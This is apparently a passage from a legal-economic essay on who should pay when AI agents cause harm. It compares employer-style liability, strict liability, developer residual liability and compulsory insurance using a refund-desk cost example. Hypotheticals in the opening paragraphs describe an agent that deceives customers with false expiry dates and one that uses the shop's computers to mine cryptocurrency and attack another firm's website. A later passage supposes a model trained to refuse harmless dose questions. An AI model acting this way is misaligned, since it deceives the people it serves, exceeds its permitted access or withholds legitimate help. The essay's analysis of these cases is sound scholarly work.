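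Suppose the shop tells its refund agent to keep costs down, and the agent starts giving customers false expiry dates. The log connects the messages to the instruction, so this is not a frolic. If the agent instead used the shop's computers to mine cryptocurrency and knocked another firm's website offline, it would have left its task altogether. Under Yao's approach, that firm would have to seek compensation from the developer.

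Yao's approach suits consumers better than employers. Yao compares an agent that chooses its own way of reaching a goal to an independent contractor, and would place liability on the developer or deployer that gave it such wide powers. That is reasonable for Heyneman, who could hardly have designed a spending limit for the agent himself. But a shop that puts an agent to work can be both its user and its deployer, and the comparison with a contractor might let the shop pay less if its instructions were vague, even though a clerk given vague instructions would still be an employee.

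The idea of a frolic also fits AI agents poorly. Courts excuse employers because employees have private lives and motives, but an AI agent has no business of its own to pursue. The motive test that most American courts apply would therefore be hard to use. Geistfeld's proposed test for employees' private misconduct, which depends on whether the job foreseeably raised the risk, could work better. A court could ask whether the powers the shop gave its AI agent made that general kind of harm foreseeable. A shop that gave its refund agent free use of its computers and the internet might have to pay for the damage to the other firm's website, but it would have a better defence if the agent could only read complaints and draft replies.

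Yao's proposals on evidence would be useful under either test. Courts could hold missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them, which would weaken the shop's incentive to hide its refund records. Yao would also expect a well-designed agent to get confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially significant or legally important, or that affects outsiders. The refund desk could, for example, require a person's approval before the agent tells anyone that a burning smell is safe.

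### Whether employer liability can work on an agent that does not fear it

Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents may not work on AI agents. Employers rely partly on pay and promotion, but an AI agent does not necessarily care about money. It also often fails because it lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix. Programming it to value its own money could give it a reason to act against its user.

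AI agents are also difficult to monitor because they can act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and an AI system that monitors them may fail in similar ways. Penalties such as fines and prison have no obvious effect on software, and shutting an agent down may be expensive if a business depends on it.

These would be strong objections to fining the refund agent, but employer liability falls on the shop, which does care about money and so has a reason to reduce harm. Diamantis lists many precautions companies can take, including better training data, more testing before release, regular audits and software updates. They can also withdraw the agent, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Kolt also supports liability for the companies behind AI agents, and suggests allocating it based on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay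 for it.

Part of Kolt's objection still applies to the shop. If the shop cannot tell which replies are dangerous, or cannot change how the agent works, holding the shop liable will improve the agent's replies less than it improves a clerk's. The shop could still give the agent fewer safety questions or demand a better agent from the developer. Liability would therefore affect how much the shop used the agent, even if it had little effect on how carefully the agent worked.

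### The refund desk under employer-style liability

In the main example, the shop pays $440,000 a year to operate the AI agent and $30,000 for harm. Another $120,000 of expected harm, from the rare $12 million loss, goes unpaid.

Suppose the law now treats the agent as an employee, and half of the $12 million losses would count as negligence if a person had made the same mistakes. The shop then pays for another $60,000 of expected harm, or $90,000 in total. The agent costs the shop $530,000, compared with $540,000 for the clerks, so the shop still chooses the agent. Society would still be $30,000 a year better off with the clerks.

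The rule applies equally to the clerks and the AI agent, but it leaves $60,000 of the agent's harm uncompensated and only $20,000 of the clerks'. The agent therefore still has a liability advantage of $40,000, down from $100,000. This result depends heavily on how many of the large losses the court attributes to negligence, which in turn depends on the benchmark it uses.

| Share of the $12 million losses that count as negligence | Harm the shop pays for | Cost of the AI agent to the shop | Liability advantage | The shop's choice |
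|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | $30,000 | $470,000 | $100,000 | AI agent |
| A quarter | $60,000 | $500,000 | $70,000 | AI agent |
| Half | $90,000 | $530,000 | $40,000 | AI agent |
| Three-quarters | $120,000 | $560,000 | $10,000 | People |
| All | $150,000 | $590,000 | −$20,000 | People |

The shop would keep its clerks only if more than about 58% of the large losses counted as negligence. The liability advantage would disappear if about 83% did. A court that compared the agent with other AI agents might excuse most of these losses, because similar agents would have made the same mistakes. The figures hold only if the shop could pay a $12 million judgment.

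Employer-style liability would have a clearer effect on the extra work that AI agents make cheap. Under existing law, the shop gained 10 cents each time a customer asked the agent whether an old appliance was still safe. If half of the large losses counted as the result of negligence, the shop's expected damages would rise from 30 cents to 90 cents per answer. It would then lose 50 cents per answer and have no financial reason to offer the service.

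## Imposing strict liability on developers or deployers

Employer-style liability still requires a court to decide whether the AI agent's mistake was negligent. Strict liability removes that question, but a legislature adopting it must decide who pays, for which harms, and which defences to allow.

### The refund desk under strict liability

The clerks cost $500,000 a year and cause $60,000 of expected harm. The AI agent costs $440,000 and causes $150,000. If the shop has to pay for all the harm from either one, it compares $560,000 with $590,000 and keeps the clerks, which is also better for society. If strict liability applies only to the agent, the shop doesn't pay for the $20,000 of harm the clerks cause without fault, so it compares $540,000 with $590,000 and still keeps the clerks.

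Suppose a better model cuts the agent's harm to $110,000 at the same operating cost. Society should prefer the agent, because its total cost, including harm, is $550,000, compared with $560,000 for the clerks. But a shop that is strictly liable only for the agent would pay $550,000 for the agent and $540,000 for the clerks, so it keeps the clerks.

| Rule and model | Clerks cost the shop | Agent costs the shop | The shop's choice | Better for society |
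|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Existing law, original model | $540,000 | $470,000 | Agent | Clerks |
| Strict liability for both, original model | $560,000 | $590,000 | Clerks | Clerks |
| Strict liability for the agent alone, original model | $540,000 | $590,000 | Clerks | Clerks |
| Strict liability for both, better model | $560,000 | $550,000 | Agent | Agent |
| Strict liability for the agent alone, better model | $540,000 | $550,000 | Clerks | Agent |

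The mistake in the last row costs society only $10,000 a year, because the clerks cause little uncompensated harm. The loss could be much larger in a job where people cause many accidents that are nobody's fault. If the clerks caused $100,000 in uncompensated harm instead of $20,000, strict liability for the agent alone could lead the shop to reject an agent that would save society almost $100,000 a year. Applying strict liability to the task, whoever does it, would avoid this, but firms would then have to pay for accidents caused by careful employees, which employer liability doesn't require.

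Strict liability has a stronger effect on how much the shop uses the agent. Each answer about an old appliance brings in 50 cents, costs 10 cents to produce and causes $1.50 of expected harm. A shop that pays for all the harm loses $1.10 per answer, so it stops answering questions about old appliances.

Strict liability has less effect on care, because a shop that risks a negligence claim already has a reason to take any precaution a court would expect. It adds a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about. Suppose an engineer could spend $5,000 a year testing the agent on unusual descriptions of faults. If the tests cut the chance of the $12 million loss from 1% to 0.9%, they would prevent $12,000 of expected harm. The shop gains nothing from these tests under negligence, but under strict liability it saves the $12,000.

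### Choosing who pays, for which harms and with what defences

A strictly liable shop has good reason to keep people answering dangerous questions and to check the agent's replies. But it can't retrain the model, and it may not be able to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one when choosing a supplier. A strictly liable developer can retrain the model and learn from failures at all its customers, but it doesn't decide which complaints the shop gives to the agent. If both are liable for the full amount, victims can collect from whichever company can pay, and the companies can divide the cost by contract.

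The harms that strict liability covers determine which jobs it affects. Covering injuries and property damage would include the heater fire, but it would leave any liability advantage in place for bookkeeping, where mistakes mostly cost money. Covering every financial loss would go too far. If the agent's mistake caused a café to close, the shop would have to compensate the café's suppliers, who usually recover nothing when a clerk makes the same mistake.

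Defences leave victims bearing some of the losses. The most important one for the refund desk applies when nobody could have discovered the danger at the time, and most EU countries allow it in product liability cases. The $12 million loss comes from a situation nobody foresaw, so this defence could remove most of the $120,000 that strict liability is supposed to cover. A defence based on the victim's own carelessness weakens strict liability less, and it gives customers a reason to unplug a heater that smells of burning.

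### Making the developer pay when everyone else was careful

Guerra and colleagues combine negligence with strict liability in a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. The operator of a robot and the person it injures are each responsible for their own carelessness, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful. The victim doesn't have to prove the robot was defective. At the refund desk, the shop is the operator and the developer is the manufacturer.

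| | Careful victim | Careless victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful operator** | The manufacturer pays | The victim bears the loss |
| **Careless operator** | The operator pays | The operator, the victim or both, depending on the local negligence rule |

The rule can leave careless victims with nothing. If the shop had been careful, the neighbour who took the battery out of his smoke alarm could lose his whole $100,000 claim. A legislature could soften this by reducing his award in proportion to his fault instead of denying it.

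The shop has a reason to supervise the agent, because it pays if it was careless. The developer has a reason to do research, because it pays when good supervision was not enough. In the model, expected harm is wzpL/r, where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the potential victims do the activity that exposes them to it, p is the chance of an accident for a given level of care, L is the loss, and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. The manufacturer minimises its total cost:

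r + wzpL/r

For given levels of care and use, this is also the total that society wants to minimise. The manufacturer should spend on research until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of harm, or wzpL/r² = 1. For example, if $1 million of research would leave $36 million of expected harm, the manufacturer should spend $6 million, which would leave $6 million of expected harm. Spending $3 million or $12 million would raise the total from $12 million to $15 million. A manufacturer that paid for none of the harm would spend as little as possible on research.

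Guerra and colleagues also expect the rule to make safer robots cheaper. Operators who only want to avoid liability won't pay extra for safety, and they often can't judge it before they buy. But a manufacturer's price has to cover the damages it expects to pay. Suppose the better refund model costs its developer $5,000 more a year to supply but saves it $40,000 in damages. In a competitive market, the better model would be $35,000 cheaper than the old one, and shops would switch to it even if they knew nothing about its safety. With only one manufacturer, as in Langlais and Li's model, the price might not fall that far.

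Existing robots may stay in use after safer ones appear. Heavy users would upgrade first, because a safer robot needs less human care per use. Manufacturers would also have a reason to offer free updates, set expiry dates or lease robots instead of selling them. Replacing old versions is easier with an AI agent that runs on the developer's computers, since the developer can replace the model for every customer at once.

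The rule's weakness is that careful operators may use robots too much. Suppose the developer adds $120,000 to the shop's annual fee and charges nothing more for extra use. Once the shop has paid the fee, each appliance answer costs it 40 cents and brings in 50 cents, just as under existing law. If the developer instead charges $1.20 more per answer, each one costs the shop $1.60, and it stops offering them. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend charging by use. They would put the remaining liability on the manufacturer because it can pass the cost on to operators through its prices, whereas operators would struggle to give manufacturers an incentive to do better research.

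Developers would also build in logs to prove when operators had been careless. These logs would help courts, but developers have as much reason to keep records of operators' carelessness as operators have to hide them.

Guerra and colleagues assumed that a person has some control over the robot. If nobody does, their rule becomes ordinary strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence against careless victims. They acknowledged in 2021 that no legal system used the rule, so its effects were theoretical. At the refund desk, the shop would pay for the $30,000 of harm caused by its own negligence and, through the developer's fee, for the other $120,000. It would keep the clerks, but it would wrongly continue to do so after the better model arrived, because nobody would pay for the clerks' blameless accidents.

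### Misuse and benefits nobody pays for

A general-purpose AI model can also cause harm because someone misuses it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. In another, a university carelessly adapts a model, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. A general rule of strict liability would make the original developer pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this, and thinks developers would struggle to foresee or insure against every possible misuse. He also rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse.

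A misuse defence would meet much of this objection. Strict liability could cover what an agent does during ordinary tasks, and negligence law could cover misuse. The heater case involves no misuse, because the refund agent gives a bad answer to the kind of question the shop bought it to answer.

His argument about benefits is harder to answer. Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm its product causes, although the company rarely collects all the benefit. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses to harm themselves, it might train its model to refuse questions about doses, including those from worried parents. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unreasonable.

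The appliance answers could raise the same problem. Suppose they persuade some customers to throw out dangerous appliances, which saves neighbours and other outsiders an average of $1.50 per answer. Each answer is then worth $2.00 to society and costs $1.60, so the shop should offer it. But the shop receives only 50 cents of that $2.00, so strict liability would lead it to stop offering the answers.

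Some reply that a business should close if its profits can't cover the damage it does, as an English judge wrote about dangerous machines in 1880, but this argument fails when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the business. Shavell and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model refuses to do. The developer would take the money and still block the questions about medicine, unless the government paid separately for each useful kind of answer.

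He seems right about general-purpose models, whose benefits are too varied for a government to price. The argument is much weaker for a refund agent, since the shop and its customers receive nearly all the benefit. He also leaves out innovation in safety. A strictly liable shop would pay up to $40,000 more a year for a model that prevents $40,000 of harm a year, but the model would be worth nothing extra to a shop that wasn't paying for that harm.

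Vaccines are a real example of the problem. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that liability damaged the American vaccine market, and that the market recovered after Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Congress also set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, so it could protect the product and still pay the victims.

### Proof, bankruptcy and the decision to release a model

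Strict liability spares victims from proving carelessness by a company whose records they have never seen. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law could achieve much the same if courts treated a clear malfunction as evidence of fault. A victim could then take the case to a jury without expert evidence about how the developer had trained or tested its model. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

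This would help the customer whom the refund agent told to ignore a burning smell, because that answer is plainly wrong. A careful developer could still avoid liability, so some harm would go uncompensated. The shop keeps its clerks if the developer pays for more than about 58% of the large losses and passes the cost on, which the stronger version might achieve.

Negligence cases also reveal information about companies. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to look for such evidence because they could win without it, though the prospect of punitive damages would still encourage some to look.

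Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products. Strict liability may make this worse, because any evidence linking a model to an injury is enough to make the developer pay. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs of what the model did, but if anyone can download it, victims may never be able to show which model harmed them. Strict liability therefore rewards developers for offering models for download, which is the riskier form of release. Negligence has the same flaw, but a developer that chose the riskier form without a good reason could lose its defence.

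He also argues that strict liability works badly when the harm could bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can cut the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The most expensive option is by far the best for society. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability its expected costs for the three options are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, and it chooses the cheapest.

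Under negligence, better precautions can free the developer from liability. Ramakrishnan considers this a significant incentive to choose the safer options, but his own figures support a weaker conclusion. Escaping liability is worth at most $50 million to a developer that would otherwise choose the cheapest option, so it would never choose the $200 million option. It would choose the $50 million option only if it saw more than a 60% chance that a court would accept that as reasonable care. A court that applied the Learned Hand test properly would not accept it, because the $200 million option prevents another $800 million of expected harm for $150 million more. Neither negligence nor strict liability is enough by itself here, and Ramakrishnan concludes that developers also need regulation before they release their models.

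Like Shavell, Weil favours strict liability because courts in negligence cases seldom question the decision to carry out an activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a jury could similarly find that releasing a dangerous model was careless. He also thinks a developer would only make the jury angrier by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable.

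That argument is persuasive for a model with a serious known risk, but less so for a shop that replaces its clerks with software. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts defer to ordinary social habits, such as driving a longer route for the view. Using software to answer customers is becoming just as ordinary.

### Delegating care to a machine

Economists judge strict liability by its effects, but Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, defends it as a matter of justice. She argues that people owe each other human care, which means noticing others, understanding their situation and changing course to avoid hurting them. Dynamite can't provide this care and, in her view, neither can an algorithm. She concludes that a firm wrongs people when it hands its dealings with them to something that can't provide this care, even if the choice is reasonable and usually safe.

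Tilley would apply strict liability when an AI system replaces a person and negligence when it assists one. In 2015 the Associated Press published an automated story that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71% since the start of the year. The price had doubled, but the company had split each share into seven and the software misread the split. No editor saw the story before it was published, so she would apply strict liability. She would apply negligence to the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition program matched his photograph to a shoplifter's, because officers made the decision to arrest him.

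The firm that uses the AI system would pay, rather than the developer, so a shop would be liable for its refund agent. There would be a fairness reason to treat the agent differently from other machines the shop buys, because the shop chose to replace an employee who could understand a frightened customer.

The line between replacing people and assisting them could be easy to exploit. Tilley notes that Uber's test car had a safety driver, so the real case would fall under negligence even though the car was supposed to drive itself. A shop might hire one supervisor to glance at thousands of its agent's replies and claim that the agent only assisted her, so courts would need to test whether she could prevent harm in practice.

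Tilley would also apply strict liability to machines that are safer than people, so her argument doesn't solve the problem of the better refund model. She accepts that negligence should apply once a community has embraced a technology, which could end the shop's strict liability just as AI agents became widespread. But she warns that widespread use is poor evidence of acceptance when people can't refuse, and the neighbour had no say in who answered the shop's messages.

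### The proposals before legislators

The main American proposals would change the liability of developers more than that of deployers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let victims sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

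Strict liability for defects covers only harm caused by a defect. For careless design claims, the bill keeps the usual test of whether a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. It doesn't clearly state whether that test also applies to strict liability claims. If it does, the bill might not cover the refund agent's $12 million loss, which comes from a limitation that isn't legally a defect. The shop would not be liable under the bill merely for using the agent, but it would be liable in the developer's place if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. This gives the shop a reason to choose a solvent supplier.

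*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes strict liability without proof of a defect. Its model bill covers only catastrophes, and only developers of frontier models, which it defines partly by the computing power used in training. A $12 million fire loss falls far short of the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage. But the bill adds up harm over twelve months, so it might apply if the same model caused such a loss at 84 shops in one year. Ramakrishnan's bankruptcy example is a strong objection to the bill, because catastrophes are the harms a developer is least likely to be able to pay for.

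The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a second model bill, which would treat frontier models as products and let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. It would cover smaller losses, but victims would have to prove a defect.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. That would help the neighbour, who has no contract with anyone involved.

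Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would instead protect developers from many civil lawsuits if they made certain disclosures, and leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for advice they give with AI's help. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that this would leave developers little reason to improve accuracy, but disclosure could restore some of that incentive if it let customers compare systems.

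| Proposal | Liable party | Standard | Harms | Defences and limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer; a deployer that substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or stands in for an absent or insolvent developer | Negligence, broken warranty, and strict liability for defects | Injury, property damage, financial loss, harm to reputation and serious emotional harm | No strict liability for harm due solely to a substantial modification | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Judiciary Committee |
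| CLAIM Act | The developer | Easier for third parties to sue; exact terms still open | Harm from AI agents | Still open | House discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Developers of frontier models | Strict liability | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Deployers and users are exempt; five-year limit for openly released models | Model text for legislatures, published in July 2026 |
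| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, instead of the developer | Protection from many civil suits | Errors in professional work such as medicine, law and finance | The developer must meet disclosure requirements | Senate bill, introduced in June 2025 |

Both Senate bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. None of the four would make an ordinary shop strictly liable for what its AI agent does. The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking wouldn't either, and the EU's new directive mainly affects manufacturers. Any effect on the shop's choice would have to come through the fee the developer charges.

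### The administration's position

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. The administration also wants to limit those lawsuits. The Fulcrum summarises a federal framework that would protect developers when third parties misuse their tools and recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability. For the refund desk, protection against misuse claims would matter less than the administration's reliance on existing law, which leaves the agent's liability advantage in place.

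In November 2026 the administration also advised easing liability in return for disclosure, which resembles the bargain in the RISE Act. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), the reasoning behind such bargains is that companies that don't fear lawsuits can be open about their practices and let outsiders audit them. That would address Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for risks.

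Giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosure would take away claims that victims would otherwise have had. Suppose a new law had made the refund agent's developer pay for $60,000 of the large losses, and the developer had passed this cost on to the shop. Immunity would shift that $60,000 back onto the victims and raise the agent's liability advantage from $40,000 to $100,000. The shop would choose the agent, which would be the right choice only if disclosure led to improvements that cut the agent's harm from $150,000 to less than $120,000 a year. Victims would lose less if the law protected developers only from punitive damages over risks they had found and promptly disclosed, because victims would keep their claims for compensation.

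## Requiring insurance

Strict liability affects a company's choices only up to the amount the company can pay. A shop with little money could run an AI agent that might cause a $12 million loss. If the loss occurred, the shop could go bankrupt and leave the victims to bear most of it. Legislators could respond by requiring firms to carry liability insurance for their AI agents.

### Losses beyond a firm's assets

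A firm, like a clerk, can be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such a firm spends too little on preventing accidents and may take up an activity that isn't worth its full cost.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) puts this in symbols. As before, x is the spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm; y is the injurer's assets. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, but a strictly liable injurer minimises x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of the assets and the harm.

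Suppose the appliance shop is strictly liable for all the harm its clerks or its AI agent cause, but is worth only $2 million. The shop can pay for the agent's $30,000 a year of ordinary harm. The 1% chance of a $12 million loss costs the shop only $20,000 a year, because it can lose no more than $2 million. So the shop bears $50,000 of the agent's $150,000 of expected harm. The agent costs the shop $490,000 and the clerks $560,000, so it picks the agent, although the clerks are better for society.

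The shop has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A $12 million policy would cost at least $120,000 a year, and five-sixths of that would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a firm concerned only with its average costs would never buy such a policy. A firm that dislikes risk would buy one only if it had enough to lose.

The problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing. Having a person read every complaint about smoke costs $20,000 and halves the 2% chance of the large loss. A shop worth $1.5 million would skip this precaution under strict liability, because it would raise the shop's expected costs from $30,000 to $35,000. Under negligence, the precaution would lower them from $30,000 to $20,000, but the victims would bear all the remaining risk.

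AI agents make the problem worse because they let a firm do a great deal of work with few employees. Paying clerks to answer ten million safety questions a year would cost $50 million, which only a large company could afford. The computing for the same number of answers would cost $1 million, so a firm worth $2 million could afford it. At $1.50 of expected harm per answer, that firm could cause $15 million of expected harm a year.

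### How much cover would change the shop's choice

Suppose the law requires the shop to carry $5 million of cover. A fair premium, which equals the insurer's expected payout, is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. The insurer pays first, and the shop can still lose up to $2 million of its own money if damages exceed the cover. The agent then costs the shop $540,000, which is still less than the clerks cost.

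| Required cover | Premium | Expected loss of the shop's own assets | Cost of the AI agent to the shop | The shop's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $490,000 | AI agent |
| $5 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $540,000 | AI agent |
| $7 million | $70,000 | $20,000 | $560,000 | Either |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $590,000 | People |

Only insurance cover above $7 million changes the decision. The $5 million requirement still helps the victims, who would collect $7 million instead of $2 million after a large loss.

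These figures assume that the insurer knows the 1% chance and adds nothing for costs or profit. They also assume that the large loss happens at most once a year, and that the shop pays for ordinary harm itself and ignores damage to its reputation. If the insurer added 30% to the premium, cover of about $5.4 million would be enough to change the choice. If strict liability applied only to the agent, the clerks would cost $540,000 and the choice would change at $5 million of cover.

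The effect of a requirement also depends on whether a firm can count its own assets towards the required amount, as most of the American statutes that Shavell examined allow. Under such a rule, the shop could meet a $5 million requirement with a $3 million policy, and the agent would cost it only $520,000. The requirement would have to exceed $9 million to change the shop's choice.

Insurance would do much less under existing law, because a careful shop isn't liable for the $12 million loss. Its liability insurer wouldn't have to pay for that loss either, and the premium would reflect only the $30,000 of harm from the shop's own negligence. An insurance requirement works only if some other rule makes the shop liable first. Weil and colleagues recommend both strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, with larger punitive damages for risks too big to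 insure. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, on the model of nuclear power.

### Designing the requirement

A legislature first has to decide whether the shop or the developer must buy the insurance. If the shop buys it, the premium directly affects its choice between clerks and an agent, and the insurer can ask which complaints the agent handles. Requiring developers to insure gives regulators far fewer policies to check, but the cost then reaches the shop only through the developer's fee. Large developers may also struggle to buy enough cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites press reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion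 to settle a single copyright case.

The minimum cover should reflect the harm the task could cause, but full cover isn't always best. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. A $500,000 policy would cost $5,000, and full cover would cost $10,000. Someone with less than $10,000 could not take part if full cover were required, even if the activity were worth more than the harm it caused. A new business that earns money only after it starts work could be in this position.

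The legislature must also say how to count losses. If an agent gives the same dangerous answer to 300 customers, the insurer may treat this as one event or as 300. If the losses total $12 million, a policy with a limit of $5 million per event could cover less than half of them if they count as one event, but all of them if they count as 300.

Exclusions can defeat the requirement. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed a clause that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policy containing it would be useless to the burned customer. Definitions can have a similar effect. A policy that covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may cover a clerk's mistake but not an AI agent's. A mandate for AI agents would have to forbid such terms, at least for injuries and property damage.

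A firm could instead show that it has enough money of its own. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the rare large loss. If the agent's chance of a $12 million loss were only 0.1%, full cover would cost $12,000 a year, and using the agent would save society $78,000 a year compared with the clerks. Requiring $12 million in capital would keep the $2 million shop from using the agent. Capital does have one advantage when an insurer can't see how careful the firm is, because the owner's money stays at risk. A small shop would also struggle to get a bond, under which a bank or other guarantor promises to pay victims and can then reclaim the money from the shop, because the shop couldn't repay the guarantor after a large loss.

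### Motor insurance, workers' compensation and nuclear power

Massachusetts required car owners to carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But some drivers break the law and go uninsured, and others carry too little coverage, so Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey also required drivers to buy coverage against being hit by an uninsured motorist. New Jersey's insurers also paid into a fund for victims who could not collect a judgment. A legislature that required insurance for AI agents would also have to decide who pays when a shop using an AI agent lets its policy lapse.

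Workers' compensation, which many states require employers to insure, pays for employees' injuries without proof of fault. Insurers can base premiums on past claims because injuries are common. If a warehouse has 40 injuries a year at $5,000 each, its insurer can tell within a few years whether new lifting equipment has reduced the annual cost of $200,000. An insurer could learn very little from the refund desk's record about a loss that happens once a century, so it would have to study the records of many shops or inspect the agent itself.

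Nuclear power is a closer comparison for insuring large losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator buys its own insurance, all operators pay into a second layer after an accident, and the federal government backs both layers. For example, if 100 operators each owed $50 million after an accident, the second layer would provide $5 billion without anyone having paid in advance.

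The act covers about a hundred reactors in known places, under one federal regulator. CSIS points out that AI models are part of millions of business processes, run by tens of thousands of organisations. Even deciding whether a nationwide AI failure had occurred would be harder than identifying a reactor accident, so the act's layers of coverage seem easier to copy for AI than the rule that triggers them.

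### When insurers make AI agents safer

Insurers can reward precautions that a court would never ask about. For example, the engineer's tests on unusual descriptions of faults cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance of the $12 million loss from 1% to 0.9%.

| The $2 million shop's insurance | Yearly saving from the tests | Does the shop pay for them? |
|---|---:|---|
| None | $2,000 | No |
| $12 million policy, premium reflects testing | $12,000 | Yes |
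| $12 million policy, same premium for every shop | $0 | No |

With a flat premium, the shop has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own $2 million. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell proves that compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if they can't. In practice, a firm would still worry about its reputation, and an insurer could make the firm pay part of each loss.

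Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, describes early resistance to any sale of liability insurance, out of fear that it would undermine the law. The Soviet Union banned such insurance, apparently for this reason.

Fire and car insurance give better grounds for optimism. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local fire rules. Car insurers fund the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Some AI insurers are trying something similar. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures only firms whose agents meet a standard called AIUC-1, and outside testers check compliance every quarter.

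The main warning comes from the record of cyber insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and seldom held policyholders to their answers. Insurers may also have helped finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms. CSIS accepts this account but attributes the failures to a lack of shared data and reliable inspection. That explanation is plausible, and it means that a mandate alone could produce a large insurance market without making agents much safer.

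AI agents also make it harder to spread risk. Suppose 1,000 shops each pay a fair annual premium of $120,000 for full cover. If their large losses are independent, the insurer expects ten a year, costing $120 million in total, and will face more than twenty in well under 1% of years. But if all the shops use the same model and one fault can affect them all at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of losing $12 billion. The expected annual loss is still $120 million, but a $12 billion loss would take a century of premiums to cover. The insurer could then go bankrupt, and the victims would be no better off than with a judgment-proof shop.

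### The insurance market in late 2026

More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. The groups mostly used standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose wording much of the industry uses. By September, one of these clauses was on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). ISO was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

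Insurers may not use an exclusion even after it is approved. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply the one it had filed. Many policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warned that this could lead to disputes over claims. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies in November and that most business customers had not checked their policies. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

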